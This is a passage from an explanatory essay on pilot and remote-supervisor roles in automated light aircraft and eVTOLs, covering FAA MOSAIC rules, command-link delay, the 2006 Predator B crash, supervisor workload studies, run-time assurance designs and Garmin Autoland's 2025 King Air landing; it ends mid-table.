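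The closest standard the FAA has accepted is ASTM's *Standard Specification for Indirect Flight Controls* (2026), for fly-by-wire systems. It starts at the sensors that read the pilot's inputs and leaves out the controls the pilot touches, so it does not help settle the joystick dispute. A company could still use it to sell a fly-by-wire aircraft with a stick as an ordinary light-sport aircraft, provided the FAA has accepted standards for that type. While the dispute continues, Air has begun flight-testing the production version of its AIR ONE, according to Aviation Week's *AIR Eyes Mosaic Entry With Production eVTOL Aircraft*.

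ASTM started work on its *New Guide for Guide for Simplified Flight Control Systems for Piloted Aircraft* in December 2025. The draft scope defines these systems by the kind of command the pilot gives, such as a flight path or a speed, which would seem to permit a joystick. Under the draft, a failing system is also expected to fall back to indirect or direct control by the pilot. That is sensible for an aircraft with primary flight controls, but section 22.180 prohibits them in a simplified aircraft. The guide will be optional, and ASTM does not intend it to be sufficient proof of compliance, so finishing it would not make the designation available.

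Adams and Reese predicted this kind of delay before the final rule came out. Competitors have to write the standards together, but a company with a new system may not want to reveal how it works, and its rivals may gain by slowing the process. The missing standard fits this prediction but does not prove it, because the joystick dispute could explain the delay just as well. A committee will struggle to write a standard for controls while its members and the regulator disagree about which ones are allowed.

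### A step towards flying without a pilot?

MOSAIC keeps a certificated pilot in command, with the usual duties, so the two-seater's rider still could not travel alone.

The best argument for section 22.180 as a step towards pilotless flight is that it requires manufacturers to build aircraft that stay under control without a pilot flying by hand, even when the automation performs poorly. Every pilotless aircraft needs the same ability. Simplified aircraft could provide a record of how well this works while someone on board handles traffic and weather. Goodrich and colleagues thought a similar division of labour was the most likely future for personal aircraft. Adams and Reese, whose clients include manufacturers, want the FAA to extend simplified controls to type-certificated aircraft as soon as possible.

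However, this division gives the automation the work that computers already do best. The pilot still keeps a lookout, judges risks and responds to surprises, and these tasks are the main obstacles to removing the pilot. Even an excellent safety record would not show that software could do them. The evidence would also come from a category in which manufacturers vouch for their own designs and need to prevent loss of control only in likely circumstances. A regulator would probably want more evidence before letting someone who cannot fly travel alone.

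The automation should stop someone who learned on one simplified model from causing a loss of control, but a pilot who mostly watches may also add little safety for the cost of the licence.

Records of why pilots break off flights would help to show whether the licence is worth requiring. The case for a licensed pilot is weaker if the reasons are mostly ones that any passenger could recognise, such as illness or smoke, and stronger if pilots mostly step in to avoid traffic or weather that the software missed. Investigators would have to work out what the aircraft would have done without the pilot's intervention, because a successful diversion does not show whether the automation would have handled the situation safely.

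## Takeover by a supervisor on the ground

A pilot with simplified controls only redirects the aircraft or ends the flight, and someone on the ground could give the same instructions by radio. With a supervisor on the ground, the rider of the self-flying two-seater could travel without a licence. But every intervention would depend on a radio link and on a supervisor who cannot smell smoke, feel a vibration or look out of the window.

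In a remote takeover, the aircraft sends down telemetry, a stream of readings such as its position, speed and battery charge. The supervisor notices a problem, decides what to do and sends a command up over the command link. The aircraft checks that the command is genuine and still safe, then carries it out. The time budget for an onboard takeover gains two terms:

detection + telemetry delay + warning + understanding + decision + action + command delay < *T*

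*T* is still the time available before it is too late to recover. If a fault gives an alert occupant too little time to recover, a supervisor on the ground has even less.

Supervisors have advantages over owners because they are trained, on duty, and see far more flights. If one flight in 10,000 needs help, an owner might take over once in 50 years, but a supervisor who oversees 60 flights a shift for 200 shifts a year would do so about once every ten months. That is still too rare to maintain the skill without drills, but an employer can require drills more easily than a manufacturer can require them of its customers.

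### Steering by hand or choosing a manoeuvre

A supervisor on the ground can intervene by steering with a stick and watching how the aircraft responds, or by choosing a manoeuvre, such as "hold" or "land at the northern site", for the aircraft to fly itself. Communication delay affects the two methods very differently.

Some command links run through satellites in geostationary orbit, almost 36,000 km up. A radio signal takes about 0.24 seconds to travel from the aircraft to such a satellite and down to the ground. The supervisor's reply takes just as long, so even a perfect link adds nearly half a second between an event and the response to it. Ground networks and lower satellites can be much faster, although their delay may vary.

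Suppose a remote pilot tries to level a tilting aircraft by hand. The pilot rolls it back at a rate proportional to the tilt, but is always responding to the tilt as it was τ seconds ago:

rate of change of tilt = −*K* × (tilt τ seconds ago)

*K* measures how aggressively the pilot corrects. If *K*τ is below about 0.37, the aircraft levels without overshooting. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it overshoots but settles. Above 1.57 each swing is larger than the last.

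A pilot with a *K* of 2 per second answers a 5-degree tilt by rolling back at 10 degrees per second. On board, the only delay is the pilot's reaction time, say 0.3 seconds, so *K*τ is 0.6 and the aircraft settles. A satellite link raises the delay to about 0.8 seconds and *K*τ to 1.6, and the same corrections make the aircraft swing more and more widely. Real pilots anticipate, so they do better than this equation predicts. They can also correct more gently, but then they may be too slow for an aircraft that tips over within seconds.

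The half-second delay of a satellite link hardly affects the choice of a manoeuvre. An aircraft flying at 150 km/h covers 20 metres in that time, and "land at the northern site" is just as good an instruction 20 metres later. The supervisor's thinking takes much longer than the transmission. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues tested military drone pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots set a new heading or altitude and clicked "Send", and when supervising one aircraft they took about 12 seconds to respond to a traffic alert. A satellite link would have added about 4% to their response time.

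A remote human therefore belongs in the mission loop and the slower parts of the manoeuvre loop, like the ground crew of the EH216-S. Commands from the ground, like simplified controls, are of little use if the flight computers have failed.

### How a change of console destroyed a Predator

Moving control from one ground station to another can itself cause an accident. On 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B, a drone with a 66-foot wingspan, crashed at night near Nogales, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains how the aircraft lost engine power.

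The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. On whichever console was being used to fly the aircraft, one lever controlled the engine. Pushing it forward opened the fuel valve, and moving it to the middle closed the valve. On the other console, the matching lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle.

During the flight, the pilot's console froze and he switched control to the camera operator's console. He did not consult the checklist, which called for matching the levers before switching. The second console's lever was in the middle, so switching control shut off the fuel.

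The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display showed no engine readings, because a camera operator does not need them. Another display mixed engine warnings with many others without ranking them by urgency, and the same tone sounded for every fault. The second console had not frozen like the first, but the pilot could not tell. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

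After the engine failed, the aircraft ran on battery power and switched off several systems to save electricity, including its satellite communications and the transponder that showed controllers where it was. The pilot sent it onto its pre-programmed route for a lost link, which it followed while gliding down. The link was lost when it sank below the line of sight of the ground radio. The aircraft could not reopen the fuel valve and restart the engine by itself. It hit the ground within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

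The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absence of a required flight instructor as the probable cause. Repeated, unresolved console lock-ups contributed. But the design also made the mistake easy to make. In 2004, a US Coast Guard crew flying a very similar aircraft had shut down its engine in the same way and managed to restart it.

A proposal made after the crash was to block any transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles were set differently. An air taxi's ground station should go further and automatically load the aircraft's current settings into the new console, just as an onboard takeover should start from the current speed and direction. A console without levers can't have mismatched lever positions, but it could still send the aircraft to the wrong place if it took over with an old destination selected.

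### When the link fails

The supervisor can lose the link to the aircraft if a hill blocks the signal, an antenna breaks, a network goes down, or someone jams the frequency. At first the aircraft cannot distinguish a brief interruption from a lasting failure. Its designers must decide how long it waits before acting, because acting too soon causes needless diversions and waiting too long uses up battery.

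After that, the aircraft must stay under control, keep clear of traffic and terrain, and follow a route that other people can predict. The Predator's lost-link routes were poor examples. Each was a loop that the aircraft would fly until the link returned or it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route. The NTSB found that the routes were chosen without a standard, safety-based method and with too little thought for the people living under them. An air taxi cannot circle until its battery is empty, so its lost-link procedure has to end in a landing.

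People on the ground also have to know the procedure. The Predator's pilots did not know where it would go first after losing its link. One of them did not realise that he had to update the lost-link altitude when the aircraft moved to a new area. Customs and Border Protection had revised the routes without telling air traffic control. On the night of the crash, the drone descended out of its reserved airspace without a transponder signal, and neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency, which would have alerted other aircraft.

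A supervisor on the ground cannot be the last backup if the link to the aircraft can fail. Suppose an aircraft needs human help once in 10,000 flights and its link is down 0.1% of the time. If link failures are unrelated to the need for help, one flight in 10 million needs help and cannot get it. But if one in ten of the faults that require help also cuts the link, as the engine failure did at Nogales, the rate rises a hundredfold to about one flight in 100,000.

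A second link through another provider, like the one China requires for the EH216-S, protects against a network failure but not against a loss of power on board. The aircraft must therefore be able to land safely from any point in the flight without the supervisor's help. The supervisor can still improve the outcome while the link works, for example by choosing a landing site where an ambulance is waiting.

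### The 2026 trials

Joby's automated Cessna Caravan flew 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina in September 2026. According to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026), the aircraft taxied, took off, flew and landed by itself. Operators in California and at an Air Force base in South Carolina supervised it from up to 2,323 miles away. A radio signal could cover that distance in about 12 milliseconds, so the delay depends far more on the route through satellites and networks than on the distance.

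The Caravan had a safety pilot on board, according to Joby's announcement and Ryan (2026), in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*. *Look, Ma, no pilot* (Komando, 2026) wrongly reported that it had none. The pilot made no control inputs, which is good evidence that the automation could handle ordinary flying and real weather, including reroutes around thunderstorms. But commands from the ground are not included in that count, and their number would be a better measure of how much the aircraft relied on its supervisors. Having a pilot on board would also have made a lost link much less dangerous.

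Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes Landmark U.S. Defense Exercise with Autonomous Flight Technology* (2025) describes an earlier military exercise over the Pacific that also had a safety pilot on board. The exercise covered more than 7,000 miles in over 40 hours of flying and was managed mainly from Guam, more than 3,000 miles away. AIN reports that Reliable Robotics, another US developer, flew its automated Caravan at Albuquerque's airport in 2026 with a safety pilot on board and a remote pilot in Mountain View, California.

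For a week in late August, Elroy Air flew its Chaparral from Houma-Terrebonne Airport in Louisiana with no safety pilot or anyone else on board. These were the first uncrewed flights in the FAA's eVTOL pilot program. The Chaparral is a hybrid-electric aircraft that takes off vertically and carries more than 500 pounds of cargo. *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana* (Popa, 2026) adds that the route passed over houses and that controllers handled the aircraft alongside the airport's other traffic.

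These flights are the closest of the four to a pilotless taxi service, because nobody on board could have taken over. But a week of flights carrying spare parts and cans of water is a very small sample, and a cargo aircraft can come down in an empty field without injuring anyone on board.

### Wisk's Generation 6

Wisk wants to carry passengers this way in its Generation 6, which has four passenger seats and no flight controls on board. In December 2025, Tyler Painter told Congress on Wisk's behalf that remote crew would supervise the aircraft and talk to air traffic control (*Written Testimony of Tyler Painter*, 2025). At first it would fly only predetermined routes to predetermined destinations. This restriction makes the supervisor's job easier, because engineers can study every route and landing site beforehand. It also makes the aircraft less personal, since an owner could not choose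 to land in a field near a friend's house.

The aircraft is in early testing. Wisk Aero's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2025) announced the aircraft's first flight on 16 December 2025, which consisted of a vertical take-off, a hover and some stabilised manoeuvres at Hollister, California. A second aircraft made a similar flight in spring 2026. *Wisk Aero Expands Autonomous Flight Test Fleet* (Wylie, 2026) reports that the next phase would include the transition from hovering to flying on wings.

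Wisk has applied for an FAA type certificate but does not have one. In October 2026 it opened a test landing pad at Hollister's airport, where it plans to practise landing without GPS and navigating in low visibility. AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) describes a schedule that starts with a piloted helicopter carrying sensors, followed by Generation 6 hover tests and harder manoeuvres between late 2026 and early 2028. That leaves little time for delays if Wisk is to carry passengers by the end of the decade. Archer expects to complete its purchase of Wisk from Boeing by the end of 2026.

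A former Wisk manager has sued the company, alleging that it rushed software testing and retaliated against people who raised safety concerns (Walsh, 2026, *Former Wisk Manager Sues Over Alleged eVTOL Software Testing Issues*). These are only allegations, but they concern the software, which is the most important part of the design because Generation 6 passengers have no controls to correct its errors.

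In Wisk's business plan, one "multi-vehicle supervisor" oversees three aircraft. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) reports that the company considers this ratio essential to affordable service. If a supervisor costs as much as a pilot, overseeing three aircraft cuts the labour cost per aircraft by 67%. The saving rises to 80% with five aircraft and 90% with ten. Most of the saving therefore comes at low ratios, so an operator has less reason to push for very high ones.

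US rules currently restrict one person from flying several uncrewed aircraft (Daleo, *NASA, Boeing's Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough*). Wisk would have to persuade the FAA that its ratio of supervisors to aircraft is safe.

### How many aircraft can one person watch?

Queueing theory gives a first estimate. Suppose requests for the supervisor's attention arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each takes *s* seconds on average. The supervisor is then busy for a fraction ρ = λ*s* of the time, and a new request waits on average

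wait = *s* × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

As ρ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit. In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler (2025) applied this formula to a simulated air taxi route between San Jose and San Francisco. The only tasks they counted were radio calls to air traffic control, which took about 14 seconds each.

| Aircraft per supervisor | Share of time on radio calls | Average wait for a call | Longest queue in half an hour, on average |
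|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 5.3 calls |

Tripling the number of aircraft makes the average wait nearly ten times as long. In one simulated half hour with 12 aircraft, the supervisor talked for 11 and a half minutes without a break.

Saephan and Sadler cite research in which operators performed worse when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. Six to ten aircraft would keep a supervisor roughly within that range, although they doubt that the same limits apply to supervising aircraft. Their model is a best case because it allows no time to switch attention between aircraft. If switching added five seconds to each call, a supervisor with ten aircraft would be busy 92% of the time, and the average call would wait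 more than three minutes. With four aircraft, the average wait would be about 12 seconds.

Tests with people suggest lower limits than six to ten aircraft. The call times came from a 2022 experiment with 12 licensed pilots. Pilots handling 12 aircraft at once rated their workload close to the top of the scale. Even with four aircraft, they often used the wrong call sign or radio frequency.

In their own experiment, Monk and colleagues had 15 drone pilots manage one, three or five aircraft for 40 minutes. The pilots had to send each aircraft to a series of sites, have it circle at each one for a few minutes, and avoid conflicting traffic.

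| Measure | One aircraft | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response to a traffic alert | 12 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Conflicts in which the pilot lost safe separation | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Extra time circling after a task was finished | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |

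The pilots responded well to alarms however many aircraft they were supervising. Only one of the three losses of separation came from a slow response. In the other two, the pilots returned to their planned course too soon. With more aircraft, they did worse at tasks that no alarm prompted, such as noticing that an aircraft had finished its task. Three and a half extra minutes of circling only wastes a surveillance drone's time, but an eVTOL hovering that long over a landing pad could use up its reserve. The pilots said three aircraft was about the most they could comfortably manage.

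Researchers at NASA's Langley centre and the Florida Institute of Technology reached a similar conclusion using mock-up displays. They found that operators could deal with only one problem at a time, and that going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task, according to Aerospace America. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, warned that the number of aircraft one operator can supervise depends on what the operator has to do.

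The number of aircraft may be the wrong measure of a supervisor's workload. Research presented to a NASA working group in 2025 identified communication as the main driver of workload, according to Commercial UAV News. Wisk hopes to replace much of the talking with digital messages, which would let one person handle more aircraft but would also leave supervisors with less to do. Four aircraft already fall below the 40% mark in the radio-call model, and people who have little to do are bad at noticing when something goes wrong. A ratio of aircraft to supervisors that is low enough for emergencies may therefore give supervisors too little to do on routine flights to stay alert.

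In July 2026 Wisk and NASA tested one supervisor with three simulated aircraft in the San Francisco Bay Area, in routine and emergency scenarios. The controllers used their existing tools and procedures. Wisk Aero's *Wisk and NASA Simulate Multi-Aircraft Autonomous Flight Operations in Controlled Airspace* (2026) lists measurements of response time, awareness and workload but gives no results, so outsiders cannot judge how close the supervisors came to their limits. Wisk said the test gave evidence that the ratio is feasible. NASA was more cautious, writing in a research overview quoted in AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* that one pilot "could potentially manage multiple aircraft remotely" in the future. Three aircraft per supervisor is consistent with the earlier experiments, but Wisk has set no date for trying it with real aircraft.

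### When every aircraft needs help at once

The queueing formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but a thunderstorm, a closed landing site or a network failure can affect every aircraft at once.

Suppose each of three aircraft has a one-in-1,000 chance of needing help in any minute. The chance that two or more need it in the same minute by coincidence is about three in a million. If an event that affects all three occurs once in 100,000 minutes, or about 70 days of continuous flying, its chance in any minute is ten in a million. Shared events would then cause about three times as many overlaps as coincidence, and they would involve all three aircraft, while coincidental overlaps would usually involve two.

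Monk and colleagues' study included pairs of simultaneous traffic conflicts. Pilots responded to the alert for the aircraft they were already watching after about 17 seconds and to the other after about 30. Some did not notice the second conflict until it became urgent and a new alarm sounded. At roughly 15 seconds each, a pilot would need 45 seconds to deal with three simultaneous conflicts and 75 seconds for five. The less urgent alerts in the study came at most 55 seconds before a predicted loss of separation, so on this rough estimate one person could barely handle three simultaneous conflicts and could not handle five.

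An operator can prepare for bad weather by keeping spare supervisors on call or by flying fewer aircraft when storms are likely, so the safe ratio of aircraft to supervisors changes with the forecast. Spare supervisors help only if they can take over quickly, and each transfer between consoles risks repeating the mistake made at Nogales. About 70% of the pilots in the NASA experiment would have accepted automatic avoidance of urgent conflicts, which would leave the supervisor only the slower decisions.

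Spare supervisors cannot help in a network failure, because they lose contact with the aircraft too. Every aircraft then starts its lost-link procedure at the same moment. If three of them are programmed to use the same emergency landing pad, they will all head for it, and nobody can redirect them. The operator has to prevent this before take-off by giving each aircraft its own landing site or landing time.

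## Automatic fallback when nobody can take over

A network failure can cut off every supervisor on the ground, and a fault in a low hover can leave the person on board two seconds to respond. In either case, an automatic fallback has to abandon the planned trip and end the flight safely without human help. It doesn't have to account for the passenger's destination, schedule or comfort, so engineers can make it much simpler than the automation that normally flies the aircraft, and easier to check.

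### A complex controller and a simple backup

In the classic design, called Simplex, a complex controller flies the aircraft while a monitor repeatedly checks a safety condition. If that condition is about to fail, a simpler, verified backup takes control.

Simplex is a form of run-time assurance, which protects the aircraft through checks made during flight. Design-time assurance, the usual alternative, requires engineers to show beforehand that the software will behave correctly. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) allows run-time assurance for complex functions that lack design-time assurance. Its title covers aircraft in general, while an earlier title, which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues give in a paper on the standard's revision, mentioned only unmanned aircraft.

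The monitor has to act while the backup still has room to work. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 30 m/s, 100 m above the ground, and the backup can slow it at 4 m/s². Stopping takes 112 m, so a crash is already unavoidable, although nothing has gone visibly wrong. The monitor therefore has to predict what would happen if the backup took over immediately:

margin now = smallest margin at any point in the backup manoeuvre, if it started now

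The complex controller may continue as long as this margin is above zero. The manoeuvre must also end in a state that the backup can maintain, such as level flight.

Designers can add margin in case the prediction is wrong, but the backup will then take over unnecessarily more often. If the complex controller fails once in 10,000 flights and the monitor intervenes wrongly once in 1,000, about ten out of eleven fallbacks are unnecessary. Each one diverts passengers from their destination, and an unplanned landing has its own risks.

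### Stopping above an undetected obstacle

In *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied this design to an air taxi descending to land. The main automation, or mission layer, would use neural networks to recognise objects. They argue that nobody can fully verify such networks, so they added a safety layer. It uses lidar, which measures distance with laser beams, and a conventional algorithm that finds obstacles from the geometry of the reflections.

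The safety layer compares the obstacles it finds with those the mission layer has detected. If the mission layer has missed one in the landing path, the safety layer stops the descent and makes the aircraft hover. It waits as long as it safely can, because the mission layer might still detect the obstacle and avoid it.

This works only if the aircraft can stop within the distance at which the lidar is certain to detect an obstacle:

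*vL* + *v*² ÷ 2*a* ≤ *D*

Here *v* is the descent speed, *L* the computing delay, *a* the deceleration and *D* the detection distance. In the worst case that Bansal and colleagues considered, with strong wind, a full load and two failed engines, the aircraft can slow at only 1.34 m/s². If *D* is 50 m and *L* is half a second, it must descend no faster than 10.9 m/s.

The aircraft can usually brake much harder than that. Bansal and colleagues therefore had the control software continuously estimate the available deceleration, which averaged 4.25 m/s² in a moderate simulated wind. In the 50 m example, this raises the speed limit to 18.6 m/s. In their simulation, the method cut the time needed to land from 100 m by 34%.

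The faster descent is riskier if conditions suddenly change. If gusts and engine failures cut deceleration to its worst-case value while the aircraft is travelling at 18.6 m/s, it needs almost 140 m to stop but can be sure of only 50 m of warning. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this gap, though a collision would also require an obstacle in the way at that moment.

Small obstacles are also harder to detect at a distance, because the laser beams spread apart. In the paper's simplified detection model, with beams one degree apart, a surface half a metre across, roughly the width of a person seen from above, is certain to be detected only within about 14 m. An aircraft that had to stop for people on the pad would therefore be limited to about 9 m/s, even with the better estimate of its braking.

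The aircraft had no collisions in the simulations. It stopped above obstacles in its path and landed normally when an obstacle was just outside that path. But the simulations had no real mission layer and treated every obstacle as one that the mission layer had missed, so they do not show how often the aircraft would need to stop.

The descent resumes if the obstacle moves or the mission layer detects it. Otherwise, a person has to intervene, perhaps remotely. The design prevents the collision, but the aircraft uses battery power while it hovers waiting for help. If the command link is also down, nobody can end the hover. A complete fallback would have to fly the aircraft to another site while it still had enough energy.

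*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper about cars, identifies a similar limitation in earlier run-time monitors. Those monitors mainly check for immediate dangers, such as a collision, and not whether the vehicle can finish its trip within its remaining budget, which for an eVTOL is its battery charge.

### Tests on a fighter jet

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is a military precedent for run-time assurance. When the system predicts that the jet will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a gentler version on a modified F-16 over five flights in September 2024. A pilot tried to break limits on altitude and g-force and to cross a virtual boundary.

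Their system does not switch abruptly to the backup, which in these tests was a level 180-degree turn. It blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ is close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot flies normally, and is 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control.

The system completed all 14 test points. It kept the jet on the right side of the boundary and between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The g-force went over its limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the system's model predicted. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the jet bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some.

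The flights are good evidence that a monitor can keep a real aircraft within limits despite persistently bad commands. But the aircraft was working properly, and the safety guarantee depends on a simplified model that ignores wind. Blending also makes most sense for a pilot who is usually right, and designers would probably want to disconnect a failed flight computer completely. A level turn does not end the flight, so an aircraft with nobody to take over still needs a way to land.

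### Garmin's Autoland, step by step

Garmin, an avionics manufacturer, sells a fallback system called Autoland that takes over and lands a small aeroplane when the pilot can no longer fly. The Air Current reports that Autoland was inspired by a 1999 Learjet crash that killed six people, including the golfer Payne Stewart. The aircraft lost cabin pressure, and its pilots did not respond to controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed.

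Autoland was first certified in 2020. The steps below come from the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, Franklin's EASA article *Emergency Autoland* (2021), and Garmin's announcement, published by AviationPros as *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System* (2019).

| Stage | What Autoland does |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Starts when a pilot or passenger presses a button. Also starts if the pilot does not respond after erratic flying or after an automatic emergency descent |
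| Choice of airport | Considers airports within 200 nautical miles that have a GPS approach, and weighs runway size, weather, terrain, distance and fuel |
| Radio calls | Transmits an emergency code and a Mayday call. After 25 seconds, announces "pilot incapacitation", the airport, the runway and the time to landing |
| Approach | Avoids known terrain and bad weather, circles if it needs to lose height, and lowers the flaps and landing gear |
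| Landing | Raises the nose for touchdown, brakes along the centreline and shuts down the engine |
| Afterwards | Stays on the runway and announces that the aircraft is blocking it |

According to the magazine Twin & Turbine, the software ranks the airports in 0.8 seconds or less. Screens and a recorded voice tell the passengers what is happening, and they can talk to controllers through a touchscreen. A pilot can cancel Autoland by pressing the autopilot button once.

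Autoland relies on other people to keep out of its way. According to the FAA, it does not avoid other aircraft, follow controllers' instructions, check for notices of closed runways, or detect people and equipment on the runway. The Air Current reports that it also cannot break off a landing and try again. Controllers can usually clear a runway for one emergency, but a pilotless eVTOL heading for a busy city pad would need to handle more of these tasks itself.

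Garmin also certified Autoland to lower reliability standards than the automatic landing systems on airliners, which need two or three copies of important equipment. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that losing the crew is already a "post-catastrophic" event. Even a system that failed once in 100 uses would save most flights that had lost their only pilot. But in an aircraft designed to fly without a pilot, the fallback is part of the normal protection against software failures, so a regulator has good reason to require it to be more reliable.

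### The King Air over Colorado

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, the aircraft had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers, and suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that both pilots immediately put on oxygen masks.

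Garmin's emergency descent mode engaged automatically. This mode takes the aircraft down to 15,000 feet, and Autoland begins if the pilots do not intervene, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated. The tower controller, who thought the aircraft had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic, and the aircraft landed safely.

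Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator said the pilots had deliberately left Autoland on and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud, over mountains and in icing conditions, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure.

In *He Says, She Says*, pilot trainers Joe and Deanna Casey disagree about that decision. Joe thinks the crew should have flown the aircraft themselves, and worries that other pilots will learn to press buttons in an emergency. He does not count the flight as a true save because he expects the crew would have landed safely without Autoland. Deanna would probably have taken over too, but she defends the crew's right to decide based on information only they had.

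Garmin confirmed that this was Autoland's first start-to-finish use in an actual emergency (King Air magazine, *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*). It was still the only one on record in October 2026, when more than 2,500 aircraft had the system (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would still have had a 50% chance of succeeding. Most of the evidence comes from Garmin's own testing, which included 800 flights in one model by spring 2019.

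Autoland was designed for emergencies like the one reported in AIN's *NTSB: Passenger Safely Lands King Air C90A after Pilot's Cardiac Arrest* (2026), in which the pilot died during a 2024 flight and a passenger had to land the aircraft.

### Who was in command?

The King Air's pilots kept their legal authority throughout the flight. The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, but the operator cited the pilot in command's power under section 91.3 to deviate from the rules in an emergency. The pilots could also have cancelled Autoland at any time.

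The crew could not adjust the system. They could only supervise it, or switch it off and handle everything themselves. The operator called Garmin's emergency systems "binary (all-or-nothing)". Other pilots heard one of the crew explain on the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and changing frequency would have meant cancelling the landing.

The landing showed another mismatch between authority and responsibility. According to The Air Current, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if it had gone wrong. Yet they could not have learned from the flight manual, for example, that Autoland could not abandon a landing.

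Letting pilots change the radio frequency or airport without cancelling Autoland would reduce the mismatch, but each added option would give them another chance to make a mistake. Anna Dietrich told The Air Current that automating a whole function is generally safer because it leaves less room for errors between human and machine. Garmin had a similar concern about frightened passengers, so it put the touchscreen they use well away from the flight controls and the autopilot button.

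Autoland made the false announcement because it infers whether a pilot can fly only from indirect signs, such as low cabin pressure followed by no response. It could not distinguish two pilots who chose to leave the controls alone from two who had passed out. The broadcast presented the inference as fact, when "No response from pilot" would have been more accurate. AvBrief cites a report that the local fire department was puzzled to find nobody who needed treatment.

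Autoland could also fail to start when it is needed, which could be deadly. A pilot confused by lack of oxygen, for example, might press a few buttons and appear responsive. It is therefore sensible to start the system when in doubt and let a capable pilot cancel it. But a pilot who is still confused could cancel it too, and the software cannot distinguish that pilot from one who has recovered.

The self-flying two-seater could avoid most of this problem by never depending on its rider's condition. Its designers would still have to decide whether the rider may cancel a fallback. A qualified pilot who cancels Autoland can fly the aircraft, but a rider who cannot fly has no safe alternative. It would be better to let the rider request a different landing site but not switch off the fallback.

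### Parachutes and the height they need

Autoland may fail if the aircraft has a mechanical fault, runs out of fuel or has jammed controls. A whole-aircraft parachute can still work in those cases. Cirrus introduced one on its light aeroplanes in 1998 and credits it with saving 270 lives since its first real use in 2002, according to The Air Current. Pilots who used the parachute faced criticism similar to what the King Air crew received, because some of those pilots might have been able to land normally.

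A parachute needs height to open. If an eVTOL loses all thrust in a 60 m hover and its parachute fires immediately but takes 3 seconds to open fully, only 16 m are left in which to slow down. If an occupant first takes 3 seconds to pull the handle, the aircraft would fall 177 m before the canopy is open, which is more than the EH216-S's maximum height of 120 m.

An automatic trigger saves those 3 seconds, but if it fires by mistake, it ends a normal flight. The minimum height also depends on how the aircraft is moving. Fast forward flight helps fill the canopy, while a steep dive loses height quickly. A manufacturer therefore has to determine the minimum for each condition by testing the particular aircraft and parachute.

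Nobody can choose where a parachute comes down. An aircraft descending at 7 m/s from 300 m takes 43 seconds to reach the ground, and a 5 m/s wind carries it more than 200 m in that time. In a city, it could land on a road, a power line or the edge of a roof. An eVTOL's rotors must also stop in time to avoid catching the parachute's lines.

A parachute therefore does not protect an eVTOL during the lowest part of each take-off and landing, when the aircraft depends on enough spare motors, batteries and computers to keep flying after a failure.

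### A place to land and the energy to reach it

Autoland can choose from airports up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) away and lands on a runway with a published approach. The EH216-S has a range of 30 km, so an aircraft like it may have only a few usable sites within reach. A park that was empty when the operator surveyed it could be full of people when the aircraft needs to land there.

Operators can deal with this before take-off by planning each route so that a known emergency site is always within range. Someone must then keep those sites clear, or the aircraft must detect that one is blocked and go elsewhere. A fallback landing can also leave other aircraft short of landing sites. The King Air blocked its runway after stopping, and an eVTOL that shut down on a single city pad would close it to every aircraft behind it.

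Each extra option takes energy. Consider again an eVTOL that cruises at 150 km/h and uses four times as much power in the hover:

| Part of the diversion | Energy, in minutes of cruising |
|---|---|
| Fly 10 km to the emergency site | 4 |
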